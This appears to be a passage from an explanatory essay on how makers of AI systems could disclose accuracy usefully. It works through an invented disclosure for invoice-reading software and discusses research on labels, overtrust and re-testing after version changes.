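The instructions are for the organization that uses the system, so an employer would receive the accuracy figure for a hiring tool but a job applicant might never see it. A general chatbot does not become high-risk just because people ask it for advice. Companies that make general-purpose models have separate duties to document them for regulators and for businesses that build on them, but these do not include publishing an accuracy figure.

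### A disclosure someone could use

The maker of software that reads invoices and enters them into a company's accounts could advertise it as "94% accurate". The invented disclosure below gives the same result in a form that a customer could apply to her own work.

| Part of the disclosure | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Result | 94 of 100 invoices read correctly (95% interval: 87% to 98%) |
| Scoring | Correct only if the supplier, date and total are all right |
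| Selection | Random draw from 5,000 invoices that 40 small firms received in September 2026 |
| Results by type | Printed: 79 of 80 (93% to almost 100%); photographed: 15 of 20 (51% to 91%) |
| Five readings of each invoice | 91 right every time, 4 wrong every time, 5 mixed |
| Known failures | Drops the minus sign on credit notes; confuses 1 and 7 in creased photographs |
| Human comparison | One clerk read 99 of the 100 correctly, including all six that the software got wrong |
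| Test conditions | Version 3.2, October 2026, English only, full-size images |
| Difference from the product | The phone app shrinks photographs first, which the test did not cover |

A builder who receives 200 invoices a month, 180 of them as photographs from building sites, would expect 12 errors from the headline figure, but she should expect about 45 based on the results by type. That estimate is uncertain because it rests on only 20 photographs. The interval for photographed invoices ranges from about 16 errors to 88.

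She could reasonably let the software handle the printed invoices and type in the rest herself. Or she could test it on 30 of her own photographs, which would give her more evidence of how it performs on her work than the maker's test did. She should run the test in the phone app if that is what she will use later.

The repeated readings show that if she ran every invoice twice and checked those where the results differed, she would catch some of the five mixed cases. She would miss any invoice that the software misreads the same way every time.

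Any clerk would notice that a dropped minus sign had turned a refund into a bill. If the builder found this error without warning, she might conclude that the software couldn't be trusted with numbers at all. She knows from the list of known failures to check credit notes by hand, and the software's correct results on 79 of 80 printed invoices are a reason to keep using it for other invoices.

The interval around 94% accounts only for random sampling error from those 5,000 invoices. It doesn't account for a firm whose suppliers use unfamiliar layouts, so the selection row matters as much as the result.

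### Would it help?

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) argues that parents, teachers and doctors are unlikely to look at leaderboards or technical papers when deciding whether to use a system, and proposes a short standard label like those on food. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) describes an earlier study in which non-experts found long model cards harder to understand than a short one, though the short one made the AI seem slightly less trustworthy.

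People respond to a figure if it is brief and appears when they need it. Yin and colleagues stated the accuracy in one sentence and repeated it beside every prediction. The invoice software could do the same by showing "photographed invoices: 15 of 20 correct in our test" whenever someone uploads a photograph, with the full table one click away. The full table would still help an accountant choosing software for a whole firm, or a journalist comparing products. But none of these studies tested whether showing results by type, with intervals, leads people to hand over the right tasks.

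A published figure can also make people trust a system too much. Speed-dating participants who were told the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more than those given no figure, although its predictions were no better. A prominent "94%" would probably encourage customers to rely on the software for photographs too, even though it fails on them a quarter of the time. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that confidence scores can also give false reassurance when the test material differs from actual use.

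Replacing the accuracy figure with a seal of approval might not be safer, since a seal doesn't show where the system fails. Studies reviewed in *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) have also found mixed results on whether such labels raise trust, and one suggests that they do so only for systems that people don't already consider trustworthy. A better safeguard is to print the weakest result next to the average, in the same size type.

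Test results also go out of date when a company changes the model, so the company should publish them with a version number and a date, and state in any notice of changes whether the figures still hold. Repeating the test is easy for invoices, but the new result needs careful interpretation. If version 3.2 got 94 right out of 100 and version 3.3 got 90 on a fresh sample of 100, the new version would not necessarily be worse, because two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about 30% of the time.

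The maker could learn more by testing both versions on the same invoices. Suppose the new version corrects two of the old errors and makes six new ones. That difference is too small to show that the new version is worse overall, but if all six new errors are on invoices in foreign currencies, customers who trade abroad know to check those invoices. The maker should also keep the test invoices private so that nobody can train a model on them.
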